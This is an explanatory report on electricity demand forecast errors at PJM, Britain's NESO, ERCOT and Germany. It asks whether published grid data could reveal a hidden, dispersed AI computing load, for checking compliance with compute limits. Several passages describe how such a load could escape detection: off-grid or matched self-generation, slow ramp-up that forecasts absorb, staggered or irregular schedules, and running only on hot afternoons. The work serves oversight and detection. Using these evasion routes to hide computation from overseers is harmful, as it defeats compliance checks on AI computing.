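# Electricity demand forecasting error and the detection of dispersed computing loads

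## What grid operators measure and what a hidden load would look like

Load, also called demand, is the electric power that customers draw from a grid at a given moment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Grid operators must keep generation equal to load at every moment, so they measure load continuously and forecast it. In the United States and Europe they publish both the measurements and the forecasts, which never match exactly. Weather and everyday behavior explain most of the difference, but a large undeclared computation would also add to it, wherever its computers were located. Anyone who has to check compliance with a limit on AI computing needs to know whether the published figures could reveal such a computation.

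If a million home computers each began to draw an extra 300 watts, they would add 300 megawatts (MW) to demand, or 7,200 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day if they ran around the clock. Would someone who saw only the regional total notice the increase?

PJM, the grid operator that serves 67 million people across 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has a summer peak of roughly 154,000 MW, according to its *Load Forecasting*. A load of 300 MW is about 0.2 percent of that peak. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) runs Britain's smaller grid. NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) shows that demand in March 2026 ranged from 18.1 GW to 38.2 GW, so 300 MW of computers would have added between 0.8 and 1.7 percent.

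Using daytime weekday data from July 2021 to July 2022, PJM (2023) estimated that one extra degree Fahrenheit on a hot day raised its load by about 2,600 MW. The million computers would then have the same effect as a ninth of a degree. Where load responded least to temperature, a degree changed it by only about 400 MW, so the computers would have the same effect as three quarters of a degree.

### How an operator arrives at its demand figure

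Operators do not get hourly demand by adding up customers' meters. They work from the supply side, because power that enters an area has to go somewhere:

demand = metered generation + imports − exports

Grid operators calculate demand from meters on power plants and on tie lines, the transmission lines that cross the area's border. If plants inside the area produce 10,000 MW while 1,500 MW flow in and 500 MW flow out, demand is 11,000 MW, regardless of how customers use the power. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* (2013) defines "total load" this way, but also subtracts power that goes into storage. It includes network losses. PJM's manual on load data, PJM (2026), defines each utility's hourly load using similar components: net flow over the tie lines, generation inside the utility's zone and, in the Mid-Atlantic region, a share of the losses on the 500-kilovolt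 lines. Because the total includes losses, 300 MW drawn at the wall socket adds slightly more than 300 MW to the operator's figure.

The weak term in the formula is "metered generation", because most small generators, above all rooftop solar panels, have no meter that the operator can read. A house that uses 2 kilowatts while its panels produce 1.5 kilowatts draws only half a kilowatt from the grid. The operator's demand figure is therefore net demand, meaning consumption minus whatever small generators supply locally. The notes to NESO's *Demand Data Update* describe these panels as "invisible" to the operator, which publishes only a modeled estimate of their output. NESO reported that over three days at the end of March 2026, Britain's daily solar peak went from 10.8 GW to 4.1 GW and back up to 9.5 GW. Nearly all of a swing like that appears in net demand, with the sign reversed, even if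 consumption hasn't changed.

Here, "system-level data" means demand totals for a whole grid or one of its large zones, not readings from individual customers' meters. In the contiguous United States, every balancing authority (the body that keeps supply and demand equal in a given area) reports hourly demand, generation, cross-border flows and a day-ahead forecast to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. Some of the larger ones have also reported demand by subregion since July 2018, according to Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, a guide to the dataset. PJM posts load by zone every month. EU operators must publish total load for each bidding zone (an area within which electricity trades without transmission limits) no later than an hour after the period measured. Britain's figures are half-hourly.

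These numbers have faults unrelated to forecasting. Catalyst Cooperative warns that two neighboring authorities can report different flows between them, such as 100 MWh received and 50 MWh sent. An error in a flow becomes an error in calculated demand. Catalyst's version of the data adds a column that replaces missing or anomalous values with estimates. That column suits planners, but someone searching for anomalies would want the original. PJM lets utilities freely revise their hourly loads for the current month and the three before it, so recent figures may still change. In Transmission System Demand, one of Britain's two main demand series, NESO assumes that generating stations themselves use 500 MW in summer time and 600 MW in winter time. That 100 MW difference is a third of the million computers' load.

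### How a day-ahead forecast works

A day-ahead forecast is the operator's prediction of the next day's demand in each hour or half-hour. PJM first buys weather forecasts from three vendors, averages them with weights based on each vendor's recent performance, and applies them to ten forecasting zones. Neural networks trained on past load and weather then predict demand from temperature, humidity, wind, cloud, the day of the week and holidays. Other programs find past days that resemble the coming one and use their load curves. PJM (2020) also lists recently measured load and the expected output of customers' solar panels among the inputs.

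A dispatcher at PJM then compares the models' curves, often alongside those of a few similar past days, and uses judgment to raise or lower the forecast. PJM updates its hourly forecast for the next seven days every hour, so a fair test of day-ahead accuracy must specify which version it uses. Britain's performance measure uses the published forecast in effect between 09:00 and 10:00 on the previous day. PJM's forecast is also separate from the demand that buyers bid for in its day-ahead market, which does not use the forecast.

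The models account for a load only through its effect on past demand, since this procedure doesn't use a list of the machines that customers own. The forecast therefore omits a new load at first, then includes it once enough affected days have entered the training data, without anyone having identified it.

### Error, residual and noise floor

Looking for a hidden load requires a baseline, which is an estimate of what demand would have been without that load. The day-ahead forecast can serve as the baseline, though it is not always a good one. The residual is measured demand minus the baseline, so when the baseline is a forecast, the residual is the forecast error. The table calculates the residual for four invented hours, first without the million computers and then with them.

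| Hour | Baseline (MW) | Measured, no hidden load (MW) | Residual (MW) | Measured, with 300 MW added (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 30,000 | 30,500 | +500 | 30,800 | +800 |
| 19:00 | 31,000 | 30,400 | −600 | 30,700 | −300 |
| 20:00 | 30,500 | 30,900 | +400 | 31,200 | +700 |
| 21:00 | 29,000 | 28,700 | −300 | 29,000 | 0 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors regardless of sign. Without the hidden load it is (500 + 600 + 400 + 300) / 4 = 450 MW, or 1.5 percent of average demand. This is the noise floor in the example, meaning the usual size of the residuals when no hidden load is present. NESO calculates the mean absolute error over every half-hour of a month, and its average for the year to March 2026 was 682 MW.

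With the computers running, the mean absolute error is (800 + 300 + 700 + 0) / 4 = 450 MW, the same as before. The extra load made two errors larger and two smaller by the same total amount, so an operator that tracked only this figure would miss the load. The average of the signed residuals, however, rose from zero to +300 MW, exactly the size of the added load. A steady load shifts every residual in the same direction, while ordinary errors fall on both sides of zero and partly cancel, so averaging can reveal a load smaller than the noise floor.

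The example makes the method look better than it is, because its ordinary errors happen to sum to zero, which four real errors rarely do. A run of warm evenings can make all four errors positive with no computers involved, and a single residual of +800 MW gives almost no information about its cause.

### Billed, unmetered and self-supplied loads

So far the million computers have been ordinary customers' machines on ordinary meters. Their owners pay for the power and the utility records it, so the regional total and the bills both include all 300 MW, but nobody records what the power is used for. *A Blind Source Separation Framework to Monitor Sectoral Power Demand* (Koechlin, Bovera and colleagues, 2025), co-written by statisticians at Italy's grid operator, describes how little an operator knows about this. The operator has detailed data on consumption by zone on the high-voltage network.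 Even the split between homes, services and industry has to come from many separate distribution companies, often late and only once a year.

Reporting rules narrow this gap for the largest users. EU law requires a consumer to report changes of 100 MW or more in its availability to take power. In the United States, EIA began voluntary pilot surveys of data-center energy use in March, covering 196 companies (EIA, 2026). On November 27 it proposed an annual survey of every data center of 1 MW or more (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). That survey could meet resistance. EIA halted a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners after two companies sued, as Kearney reported for Reuters. Even a complete survey would miss the million computers, because a site would need more than 3,300 of them to reach 1 MW.

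A load can also bypass the meter, for example through an illegal connection to the line outside a building. Power plants still have to produce the electricity it uses. PJM's formula does not use customers' meter readings, so the regional total rises by 300 MW, as it would for a billed load, but the amount billed does not rise. The unbilled electricity adds to what utilities call unaccounted-for energy, which is the energy delivered to a grid that neither metered consumption nor estimated losses explain.

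Computers that run on their own generator, with no connection to the grid, do not enter the total. The first term of the formula omits the generator's output, and the computers' consumption does not affect the other terms. A grid connection does not necessarily change this, because balancing authorities typically do not meter generators on the local distribution network, even large ones. In New York, for example, the operator does not meter most of the state's solar plants (EIA, 2025). If an unmetered generator starts when the computers beside it do and matches their consumption, net demand does not change. The computers appear only when the generator stops and they draw from the grid. If the operator meters the generator's full output, the total includes the load. Self-supply suits a few large sites better than a million homes, and it is becoming more common. The Institute for Energy Research,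 an advocacy group, notes that many data-center companies are turning to natural gas to generate their own power.

Solar panels that were already on the roof do not hide a new load, however, because only generation added along with the load can cancel it. Suppose a house is sending 1.5 kilowatts of surplus solar power to its neighbors at noon when its owner starts a 300-watt computation. The house now sends out 1.2 kilowatts, other plants have to make up the difference, and net demand rises by the full 300 watts.

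### Sudden, slow and intermittent loads

How easily operators can see a load that does enter the total depends on how it arrives. If all the computers start at midnight, demand in every hour of the first day is 300 MW higher than it would otherwise have been, and the forecast, made before the change, does not include the increase. This step is clearest in the first days, before the forecast begins to absorb it. PJM routinely retrains its neural networks to reduce errors, and dispatchers who keep seeing demand above the forecast curve will raise the curve. The residuals then shrink back toward the noise floor while the computers keep running. The gap remains visible against a frozen baseline, which is fitted to an earlier period and not updated with newer demand data.

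The same 300 MW could instead build up over a year, at about 0.8 MW a day. No single day would then look unusual, and a forecast that learns from recent demand could follow the rise almost perfectly. The load would be visible only against a frozen baseline, where it would be mixed with drift, the slow changes in demand that a baseline misses. Electric cars, heat pumps and new factories raise demand over the same months, while solar panels reduce it. PJM's curves for the Mid-Atlantic region show midday load in April falling between 2016 and 2023 as customers installed panels. A year of new panels could hide a 300 MW rise at noon, but not at night.

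If the computers run only from 22:00 to 06:00, they use 2,400 MWh a day instead of 7,200, and their average load is 100 MW. This leaves less consumption to detect, but each start and stop allows a comparison between neighboring hours, when the weather has hardly changed. Staggering the start times over an evening would make the change less abrupt. Forecasting models also eventually learn a fixed schedule as part of the normal daily load, just as they learn a step increase. An irregular schedule is harder for them to learn, but its residuals look more like ordinary error. Whoever runs the computers could also make them harder to detect by running them only on hot afternoons, when a one-degree error in the temperature forecast on PJM's grid already produces a load error nearly nine times the computers' draw.

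## How large demand forecasting errors are and what causes them

PJM's day-ahead forecast missed hourly load by an average of 1.60 percent in July 2026, according to *System Operations Report* (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026), a monthly presentation to PJM's Operating Committee. Earlier editions reported errors of 1.34 percent for May (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) and 1.63 percent for June (Smith and Kimmel). The error varies a good deal over the year. It was 1.02 percent in October 2025 (Smith and Kimmel, 2025) and 1.76 percent in February 2026 (Smith and Kimmel).

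Average demand over the same period converts these percentages to megawatts. Modo Energy's *PJM in August 2026* (2026) reports that PJM's hourly demand averaged 108 GW that month, 8.4 percent more than a year earlier, so August 2025 averaged 99.6 GW. Smith and Kimmel reported an error of 1.37 percent for August 2025, or about 1,365 MW. If demand in July 2026 was close to the August 2026 average, July's error was about 1,730 MW, nearly six times the draw of the million home computers. The true figures are probably a little higher, because PJM's summer errors tend to be larger at peak hours, when each percent represents more megawatts.

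NESO reports its error in megawatts. The error averaged 682 MW in the year to March 2026, up from 628 MW over the previous five years. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) lists higher errors for the next four months, with 754 MW in April, 735 MW in May, 922 MW in June and 813 MW in July. The average for those four months was 805 MW, 32 percent above the five-year average for the same months. The energy blog Watt-Logic calculated that British demand averaged 26,422 MW between November 2024 and December 2025, and 682 MW is 2.6 percent of that. July demand is lower than the annual average, so July's error of 813 MW was more than 3 percent of that month's demand.

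The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, charts the average percentage error of its forecasts made three hours, six hours and a day ahead on its *Load Forecast* page. Enverus, a company that sells competing forecasts, put ERCOT's day-ahead error at 2.20 percent in August 2025. Load averaged 66,414 MW that month, according to Potomac Economics' *ERCOT Wholesale Electricity Market Monthly Report* (2026), so the error was about 1,460 MW. Texas demand has since grown, and ERCOT (2026) reported 51,550 GWh for July 2026, an average of 69,300 MW. A 2.20 percent error at that load would be about 1,520 MW.

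German demand forecasts from 2016 to 2019 had a mean absolute error of 1,776 MWh per hour, or 3.14 percent of load. One megawatt-hour per hour is an average of one megawatt, so the units match those of the other figures.

| Grid | Period | Error (%) | Average demand (GW) | Error (MW) | 300 MW as a share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | August 2025 | 1.37 | 99.6 | 1,365 | 22% |
| PJM | July 2026 | 1.60 | about 108 | about 1,730 | 17% |
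| Texas | August 2025 | 2.20 | 66.4 | 1,460 | 21% |
| Britain | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2.6 | 26.4 | 682 | 44% |
| Germany | 2016 to 2019 | 3.14 | 56.6 | 1,776 | 17% |

Differences in percentage error are a poor guide to the operators' relative skill, because PJM has two advantages. PJM scores the forecast in place at 18:00 on the previous day, while NESO scores the one from that morning, so PJM's forecasters have at least eight more hours of weather information. PJM's territory is also much larger than Britain, and over a large area unexpectedly warm weather in one place can offset unexpectedly cool weather elsewhere. Detection depends more on the error in megawatts, so the million computers would be easier to notice in Britain even though PJM has the smallest percentage error in the table.

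### Temperature, storms and smoke

PJM's engineers explain every day on which the forecast for the peak hour was more than 3 percent off. July 2026 had seven such days. PJM counts a forecast that was too high as a positive error, but the table below reverses the signs so that, as before, a positive residual means demand exceeded the forecast.

| Date | Residual at the peak hour | Average residual over the day | Cause given by Smoker and Kimmel |
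|---|---|---|---|
| July 4 | −4.61% | −6.27% | Much cooler and rainier than forecast in the west |
| July 8 | +3.97% | +2.41% | Hotter than forecast across the grid |
| July 15 | −3.47% | −2.39% | Smoke and cooler temperatures |
| July 16 | −3.94% | −3.98% | Smoke and cooler temperatures |
| July 21 | +3.60% | +3.40% | Warmer than forecast; thunderstorms brought the peak forward |
| July 22 | +3.72% | +1.01% | Hotter than forecast across the grid |
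| July 28 | +3.40% | +0.05% | Hotter than forecast in the east |

In each explanation, the demand forecast was wrong because the temperature forecast was wrong. The smoke came from wildfires in Minnesota and Canada and lay over PJM's territory from July 15 to 17. In *July Hot Weather Operations*, Dajewski (2026) attributed temperatures 2 to 7 degrees below the day-ahead forecast largely to the smoke. Load peaked at 159,021 MW on July 15, so an error of 3.47 percent was about 5,500 MW. PJM's load changes by 2,600 MW per degree Fahrenheit in hot weather, so a temperature error of two degrees across the whole grid would produce a demand error of about that size. That error is also 18 times the power drawn by the million computers.

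Thunderstorms can change the hour of peak demand as well as its height. June 10 began hotter than forecast, but storms in the east and around Chicago then cut demand, so the load peaked early. Smith and Kimmel recorded a peak-hour forecast that was 6.00 percent too low, although demand over the whole day was only 2.65 percent above forecast. An early peak can leave positive residuals in the afternoon and negative ones in the evening even if the forecast for the day's total consumption was right. The largest peak-hour error that month, 7.47 percent on June 18, occurred because temperatures were far below forecast across the whole grid.

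Winter storms can produce the same problem. RTO Insider (2026) reported that PJM overestimated load during a storm in late January 2026, with relatively high errors.

ERCOT separates weather forecast error from load model error by publishing a backcast, which reruns the forecasting model with the actual weather.

### Solar panels and other unmetered generation

In Britain, NESO calls solar power the largest influence on the accuracy of its demand forecasts. On July 12, 2026, solar output peaked at 15.8 GW, and net demand, the demand left for the national grid, fell to 12.9 GW, the lowest of the month. A 10 percent error in forecasting the solar peak would have put the net demand forecast off by about 1.6 GW, twice the month's average error, even if the forecast of how much electricity people used had been correct.

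In March 2026 NESO found that changing or complicated cloud caused its forecast errors, which did not follow the amount of solar power. The new solar models perform well under a clear or fully overcast sky. The three worst days of that month all had solar errors around midday. The average error was 1,515 MW on March 6, 1,728 MW on March 16, and 2,094 MW on March 29, which fell between two much sunnier days. The largest single error of the year, 5.5 GW, occurred in the early afternoon of March 29.

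Wind forecasting errors also contribute. NESO blamed them for an average error of 1,401 MW on July 1, when one half-hour in the early evening was off by 4.1 GW. This is probably because small wind farms reduce net demand in the same way as unmetered solar panels.

An unexpected loss of solar or wind output looks the same as new consumption in the national total. Smoke can reduce net demand by cooling the air, so that people use less air conditioning, and at the same time raise it by dimming solar panels.

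### Holidays, habits and customers that respond to prices

Holidays are difficult partly because a model has few examples to learn from. July 4 comes once a year and falls on a different weekday each year. In 2026 it had the largest daily error among PJM's listed days, although the engineers attributed it only to the weather. Clock changes pose a similar problem. NESO's worst day, March 29, was the Sunday when British clocks went forward. Besides the solar error, NESO reported modeling errors that evening and a peak forecast that was too low. It did not name the clock change as a cause, but a sudden one-hour shift between daylight and daily routines is a plausible one.

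During the 2026 football World Cup, British electricity demand fell while matches were being played and rose at half-time and full-time, most noticeably when England played. NESO judged the effect on its overall forecast accuracy to be minimal. Demand was harder to forecast in unusual heat. NESO attributed part of the 1,324 MW average error on July 22 to changes in people's behavior at high temperatures, along with weather-forecast errors and IT faults.

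Some customers change their consumption in return for payment. NESO procured 1,808 MWh through its Demand Flexibility Service over ten days in July. The day-ahead forecast leaves this out, although NESO corrects for it when calculating its error. In the same month, PJM took eight actions to reduce load through customers who had agreed to cut consumption. A search for hidden loads that used the raw totals would have to add such reductions back, because they could offset a hidden load.

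Cryptocurrency miners in Texas respond on a much larger scale. Butler (2025), in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, counted 3,700 MW of them as of February 2025, when the state's separately listed data centers drew 1,400 MW. Miners can shut down their machines at short notice, and they have two reasons to do so. The first is price spikes, which tend to come in the evening as solar output falls. The second is that Texas bases a large customer's share of transmission costs on its demand at the moment of highest system load in each month from June to September, so a miner saves a great deal of money by switching off at those four moments. ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026) confirms that this rule produces large reductions in demand during summer peak hours.

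Nobody knows in advance which hour will set the monthly peak, so the miners guess, and ERCOT has to forecast their guesses. Butler found that ERCOT's model should predict when the market expects a peak, even if no peak follows. Miners reduce their demand less on summer days that look unremarkable. Some customers also buy predictions from a specialist such as Enverus, which issued seven alerts in August 2025 and correctly picked the peak hour of August 18 a day ahead. If all 3,700 MW switched off when ERCOT expected them to run, the error would be two and a half times ERCOT's average for that month. The opposite mistake would be more confusing for someone looking for hidden computers, because miners that kept running through an expected shutdown would look like a large new computing load.

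According to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026), Texas cut its live demand projection by 13 percent after a storm began in January 2026. ERCOT's chairman, Bill Flores, said some miners and data centers had voluntarily reduced their consumption, but the article does not attribute the whole 13 percent to them.

Some of the error comes from IT problems rather than demand. NESO spent much of 2026 moving its computer systems, and its older forecasting tools had repeated faults. IT problems contributed to two of the three worst days in July and delayed or prevented one publication of the forecast.

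### Errors that persist

An error in one hour's forecast tends to resemble the error in the hour before, a pattern statisticians call autocorrelation. For example, smoke that cools a region at noon is usually still there at three, so the forecast stays too high all afternoon. If hourly errors were independent, most would average out over a day of 24 readings, but autocorrelation leaves more of the error in the daily average. Watt-Logic describes a clear case in Britain on June 23, 2026, when demand ran above the day-ahead forecast from 8:00 onward and the gap exceeded 1,500 MW by late afternoon.

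PJM's July figures give a rough estimate of how strong the effect is. If hourly errors followed a bell curve with a mean absolute error of 1.60 percent, their standard deviation would be 1.25 times that, or 2.0 percent. The signed average of 24 independent errors would then have a standard deviation of 2.0 / √24 = 0.41 percent. On July 4 the average was 6.27 percent, about fifteen times that standard deviation.

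One bad day could be a freak, so the calculation should use the whole month. Smoker and Kimmel list daily averages for seven days. Even if the average had been exactly zero on the other 24, the daily averages for July would have had a standard deviation of about 1.6 percent. The average correlation between two hours of the same day that would produce this is

(24 × 1.6² / 2.0² − 1) / 23 ≈ 0.6

on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they move together exactly. The estimate depends on the bell curve. If extreme errors raised the hourly standard deviation to 2.4 percent, the same formula would give 0.4. At either value, a day of 24 hourly errors carries about as much information as two independent readings.

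The misses also run from one day into the next. In June and July 2026 PJM had 15 days with a peak-hour error above 3 percent. Ten of them formed five pairs of neighboring days on which the forecast was wrong in the same direction:

- June 2 and 3, too low
- June 5 and 6, too high
- June 9 and 10, too low
- July 15 and 16, too high
- July 21 and 22, too low

If the 15 days had fallen at random, one or two such pairs would be typical. Demand 3 percent above forecast on two consecutive days in June would have given a searcher little reason to suspect computers.

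Averaging still removes some errors. On July 28, demand was 3.40 percent above forecast at the peak, but the average error over the day was only 0.05 percent. On May 31, the peak-hour error was 4.37 percent and the daily average was zero. A steady load of 300 MW would have remained in both averages.

### Time of day and extreme values

Errors also vary by time of day. In Texas on August 18, 2025, Enverus measured ERCOT's average error at 1.73 percent over the whole day and 2.09 percent from 6:00 to 22:00, which implies about 1.0 percent for the eight night hours. That is a single summer day, but PJM's monthly data also show that peak hours are harder to forecast in warm weather. Smith and Kimmel reported a September 2025 error of 1.84 percent at peak hours and 1.18 percent over all hours. In cooler months, they found that the peak error was slightly lower than the overall error, at 1.17 versus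 1.31 percent in November and 1.33 versus 1.44 percent in April 2026. In Britain, the solar errors are concentrated around midday and disappear after dark.

Extreme errors are far more common than they would be if errors followed a bell curve. On a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 682 MW corresponds to a standard deviation of about 855 MW, which puts the 5.5 GW miss of March 29 more than six standard deviations from zero. With 17,520 half-hours in a year, an error that large would be expected less than once in 400,000 years. March was a difficult month, so its own average error of 985 MW is a fairer basis for comparison, but even then such an error would be expected in only about one month out of 80. The 4.1 GW error followed three months later.

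Watt-Logic found a half-hour on June 13, 2026, in which the British forecast was off by 27 percent of demand. The same analysis found that the largest error differed between two records of demand that are supposed to describe the same quantity. From November 2024 to December 2025, it was 4,931 MW using NESO's own record and 5,712 MW using the record on the market's reporting service. The average error hardly changed, at 675 and 679 MW, so the choice of record affects a search for isolated spikes much more than a search for a steady shift.

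Grid operators plan for large forecast errors. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026), which looks two days ahead, rates the potential for load to exceed the forecast as low if it is under 1,500 MW, medium if it is up to 3,000 MW and high above that. An extra 300 MW of load would, on its own, fall in the low band.

### Whether accuracy is improving

Watt-Logic put Britain's average day-ahead error at around 600 MW in the years after April 2021 and at 800 MW in the first half of 2026. NESO's own monthly figures also show an increase. The error exceeded the five-year average in 13 of the 16 months from April 2025 to July 2026, and by 69 percent in June 2026. Watt-Logic attributes the trend to solar panels, batteries, electric cars and customers who adjust their consumption, all of which make net demand harder to predict. Solar power is probably a cause, and NESO blames it too, but the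 IT faults of 2026 make it hard to say how much of the latest increase will last.

PJM's peak-hour forecast error shows no clear trend. In December 2025, RTO Insider quoted PJM staff as saying that peak-hour forecasts were still improving, with an error of 1.17 percent in November. The error was 2.09 percent in June 2026 and 1.77 percent in July, close to the 1.80 percent of August 2025. Germany's average error of 3.14 percent from 2016 to 2019 is much higher than any of these, but its grid is smaller and has a great deal of solar power, so the gap does not measure improvement over time.

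Better models seem able to reduce the error. Enverus reported an error of 1.66 percent for its day-ahead forecasts of Texas load in August 2025, a quarter less than ERCOT's 2.20 percent. If accurate, these figures mean an average error of about 1,100 MW instead of 1,460 MW. They are weak evidence, though, because they cover a single month, and Enverus was advertising its product and so had reason to choose a good one. The rise in Britain is consistent with better models reducing the error, because NESO was still using its older tools. NESO has been rebuilding its demand models with machine learning and newer weather data, but it postponed their approval from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

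A lower published error would help less in finding hidden computers than it appears to if it came from retraining models more often, because the models would also start including a new load in their forecasts sooner. ERCOT already retrains its models of cryptocurrency miners at the start of each day.

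## Choosing the baseline against which a load counts as unexplained

The published day-ahead error overstates the noise floor for anyone studying past data, because it includes weather forecast errors that they can remove by using the weather that occurred. It also hides a lasting load that is still running, because the error returns to normal once the forecast has adjusted to that load.

A published forecast is also not always the operator's best guess. ERCOT runs one model with several weather forecasts, and Woodfin and Billo (2024) explain in *Board Education* that one version uses the most extreme weather forecast for each part of the state. They add that ERCOT's posted forecasts generally left out the cuts customers make when supplies are tight, so that those customers could see the shortage coming. In summer, both practices push the forecast above actual demand. Opheim (2021) reports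 in *MTLF Performance* that ERCOT's day-ahead forecast was too high for 487 hours in August 2021, or 65 percent of the month. A hidden load raises measured demand, so part of it would only have offset this over-forecasting.

### How an updating forecast absorbs a load

Suppose an operator corrects its forecast each day by 10 percent of the previous day's error. If a load of 1,000 MW starts and stays on, the first day's forecast is 1,000 MW too low. The operator raises the next forecast by 100 MW, which leaves an error of 900 MW, then by another 90 MW, which leaves 810 MW. After *n* days the error in MW is

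1,000 × 0.9ⁿ

It halves in about a week and falls to 42 MW after 30 days.

If a forecast corrects a tenth of its error each day, a load that grows by 5 MW a day produces an error that levels off at 50 MW, where the daily correction equals the daily growth. After a year the load draws 1,825 MW, but the error has never exceeded 50 MW.

| Days | Error from a constant 1,000 MW load (MW) | Size of the growing load (MW) | Error from the growing load (MW) |
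|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 478 | 35 | 26 |
| 14 | 229 | 70 | 39 |
| 30 | 42 | 150 | 48 |
| 90 | less than 1 | 450 | 50 |
| 365 | 0 | 1,825 | 50 |

For any steady growth, the largest error is the daily growth divided by the share of the error that the operator corrects each day. If the million home computers joined over a year, adding 0.8 MW a day, the error would level off at about 8 MW. If the operator corrected only 5 percent a day, the error would level off at twice that level, and the error from the 1,000 MW load would still be 215 MW after a month.

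A load can still be detected after the forecast has absorbed it. If the constant load stops after several months, the forecast is suddenly 1,000 MW too high, so the end is as visible as the beginning was. Someone who knew the correction rate could also use the published errors to add up the daily corrections, which total 958 MW over the first 30 days. But that sum would include every other lasting change in demand over the same days, so it has the same weakness as a frozen baseline.

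Real forecasting systems are more complicated than the 10 percent rule but have similar parts. Two of the models that Opheim describes use recent history to update their coefficients, the numbers that turn temperature and time of day into a demand forecast. ERCOT applies an error correction to the others. A flowchart of the same system in *Load Forecasting Overview* (Opheim, 2019) includes a "backcast adjustment" and a "tuning adjustment" before the final forecast. Human operators then choose which model's forecast to use, and they can also see which model has recently forecast too little demand.

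### How fast forecasts recovered in 2020

The lockdowns of spring 2020 tested how quickly real forecasts adjust to a sudden change in demand. Demand fell within days, and the models had no comparable period in their training data. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, by Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), reports that French models relying on calendar and weather data performed poorly. In northern Italy, the grid operator's average forecast error was roughly four times its normal level during the pandemic, according to *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021).

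In New York, forecasting models adjusted to the new pattern within a couple of weeks. If a model corrects 10 percent of its remaining error each day, as in the example, 23 percent of the initial error is left after 14 days. At 15 percent a day, only a tenth is left, so the New York models seem to have corrected somewhat faster than the example assumes.

Evidence from later in the year is less useful for judging how quickly operators corrected their forecasts. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) found that day-ahead forecasts in US electricity markets appeared more accurate in July 2020 than in July 2019. By then, more than 100 days had passed since the first lockdowns, and even an operator correcting just 3 percent of its remaining error each day would have removed 95 percent of the original error. Demand had also partly recovered.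 *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) shows that French load returned almost to its earlier level once the government lifted restrictions. Forecasts can therefore improve because the model has changed or because demand has returned to what the old model predicted.

The choice of error measure also affects whether forecasts appear to have worsened. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found no clear pandemic trend in the daily mean of forecast errors in Florida or California, but the full spread of hourly errors showed that forecasts in Florida and New York had worsened. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) compared individual days and the distribution of errors in April 2019 and April 2020, and concluded that operators in Germany and California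 had much larger errors during the pandemic.

A forecasting competition gives a cleaner comparison, because the entrants could run fixed and updating versions of one model on the same data. The data were hourly loads for an undisclosed place with average demand of 1.1 GW. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the winning entry, whose models were trained on data from before 2020 and tested from January 18 to February 16, 2021, ten months after the break in demand. A linear regression with fixed coefficients had a mean absolute error of 22.8 MW. Updating the same regression with a Kalman filter, which revises the coefficients after each new observation, reduced the error to 11.2 MW, or 1 percent of average demand.

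The competition also showed that a baseline with fixed coefficients is not frozen if its inputs include recent demand. One entry predicted load only from the load of previous days and weeks. Its coefficients dated from before the pandemic, yet its error in early 2021 was just 14.6 MW, because each day's inputs already contained the new level of demand. Even the 22.8 MW regression had such inputs, along with a correction based on the last 24 hours of errors. That correction alone cut a neural network's error by 57 percent, from about 39 MW to 16.7 MW. A baseline for detecting a lasting load therefore needs both fixed coefficients and inputs that exclude recent demand, although this makes its forecasts worse.

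Some published forecasts are poorly corrected for past errors. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023) found that the operators' forecast errors in Germany from 2016 to 2019 were biased and highly autocorrelated, and that measured load generally exceeded the forecast in the morning and evening. A lasting load might stay visible for longer against such a forecast. But anyone who took the German residuals at face value would have found unexplained consumption in all four years, so only a change in the usual bias would count as evidence of such a load.

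### Removing weather errors with a backcast

For its backcast, ERCOT runs its current models on recorded weather and calendar data. It defines "model error" as the difference between the models' output and measured load, and charts the monthly averages. Opheim reported day-ahead errors that fell from 2.9 percent in 2015 to 2.4 percent in 2018, and Enverus measured an error of 2.20 percent for August 2025. Unlike the backcast error, these figures include weather-forecast error.

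Removing one source of error lowers the total by less than its share might suggest, because independent errors partly cancel. If *D* is the typical day-ahead error, *M* the model error and *W* the error caused by the weather forecast, then approximately

D² = M² + W²

If weather accounted for half of D² in August 2025, the backcast error would be 2.20 / √2 = 1.56 percent, or about 1,030 MW instead of 1,460 MW. Even on that generous assumption, the error in a typical hour would be more than three times the draw of the million computers.

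A backcast is more useful when averaged over many hours, because weather errors tend to last all day and often into the next. ERCOT used one to study the first weeks of the pandemic. T&D World's *ERCOT Sees Limited COVID-19 Impact on Texas Grids* reports that the backcast showed weekly energy use down by about 2 percent, little change in daily peaks, and a fall of 6 to 10 percent between 6:00 and 10:00 after allowing for the model's typical errors. Comparing total consumption with the previous year's would have mixed these changes with the effects of weather differences between the two springs.

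Several kinds of error remain in the residual. Recorded sunshine gives only an estimate of what unmetered rooftop panels produced. Weather stations miss local differences, and ERCOT used 49 of them for its whole territory in 2024. The residual also includes the effects of customers responding to prices, holidays and changes in habits.

More importantly for a search, a backcast alone does not prevent absorption. ERCOT defines a backcast as using its current models, which are trained on recent demand. If ERCOT's forecasts already include a computing load that began a year ago, rerunning the latest model with recorded weather will include that load too. The searcher needs to run a model from before the load began, using today's recorded weather.

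### Freezing the baseline and normalizing the weather

ISO New England (2020), which runs the grid in six northeastern states, built such a baseline during the pandemic. To estimate what demand would have been without the pandemic, it ran models trained only on load and weather from before the outbreak, using the weather observed in each later week. Measured load first fell below the estimate in the third week of March and generally stayed below it through May. In June and July it rose above the estimate, which the operator attributed to air conditioning while many people were still at home. Someone looking for computing loads in the same residuals could have mistaken that summer increase for a large new load.

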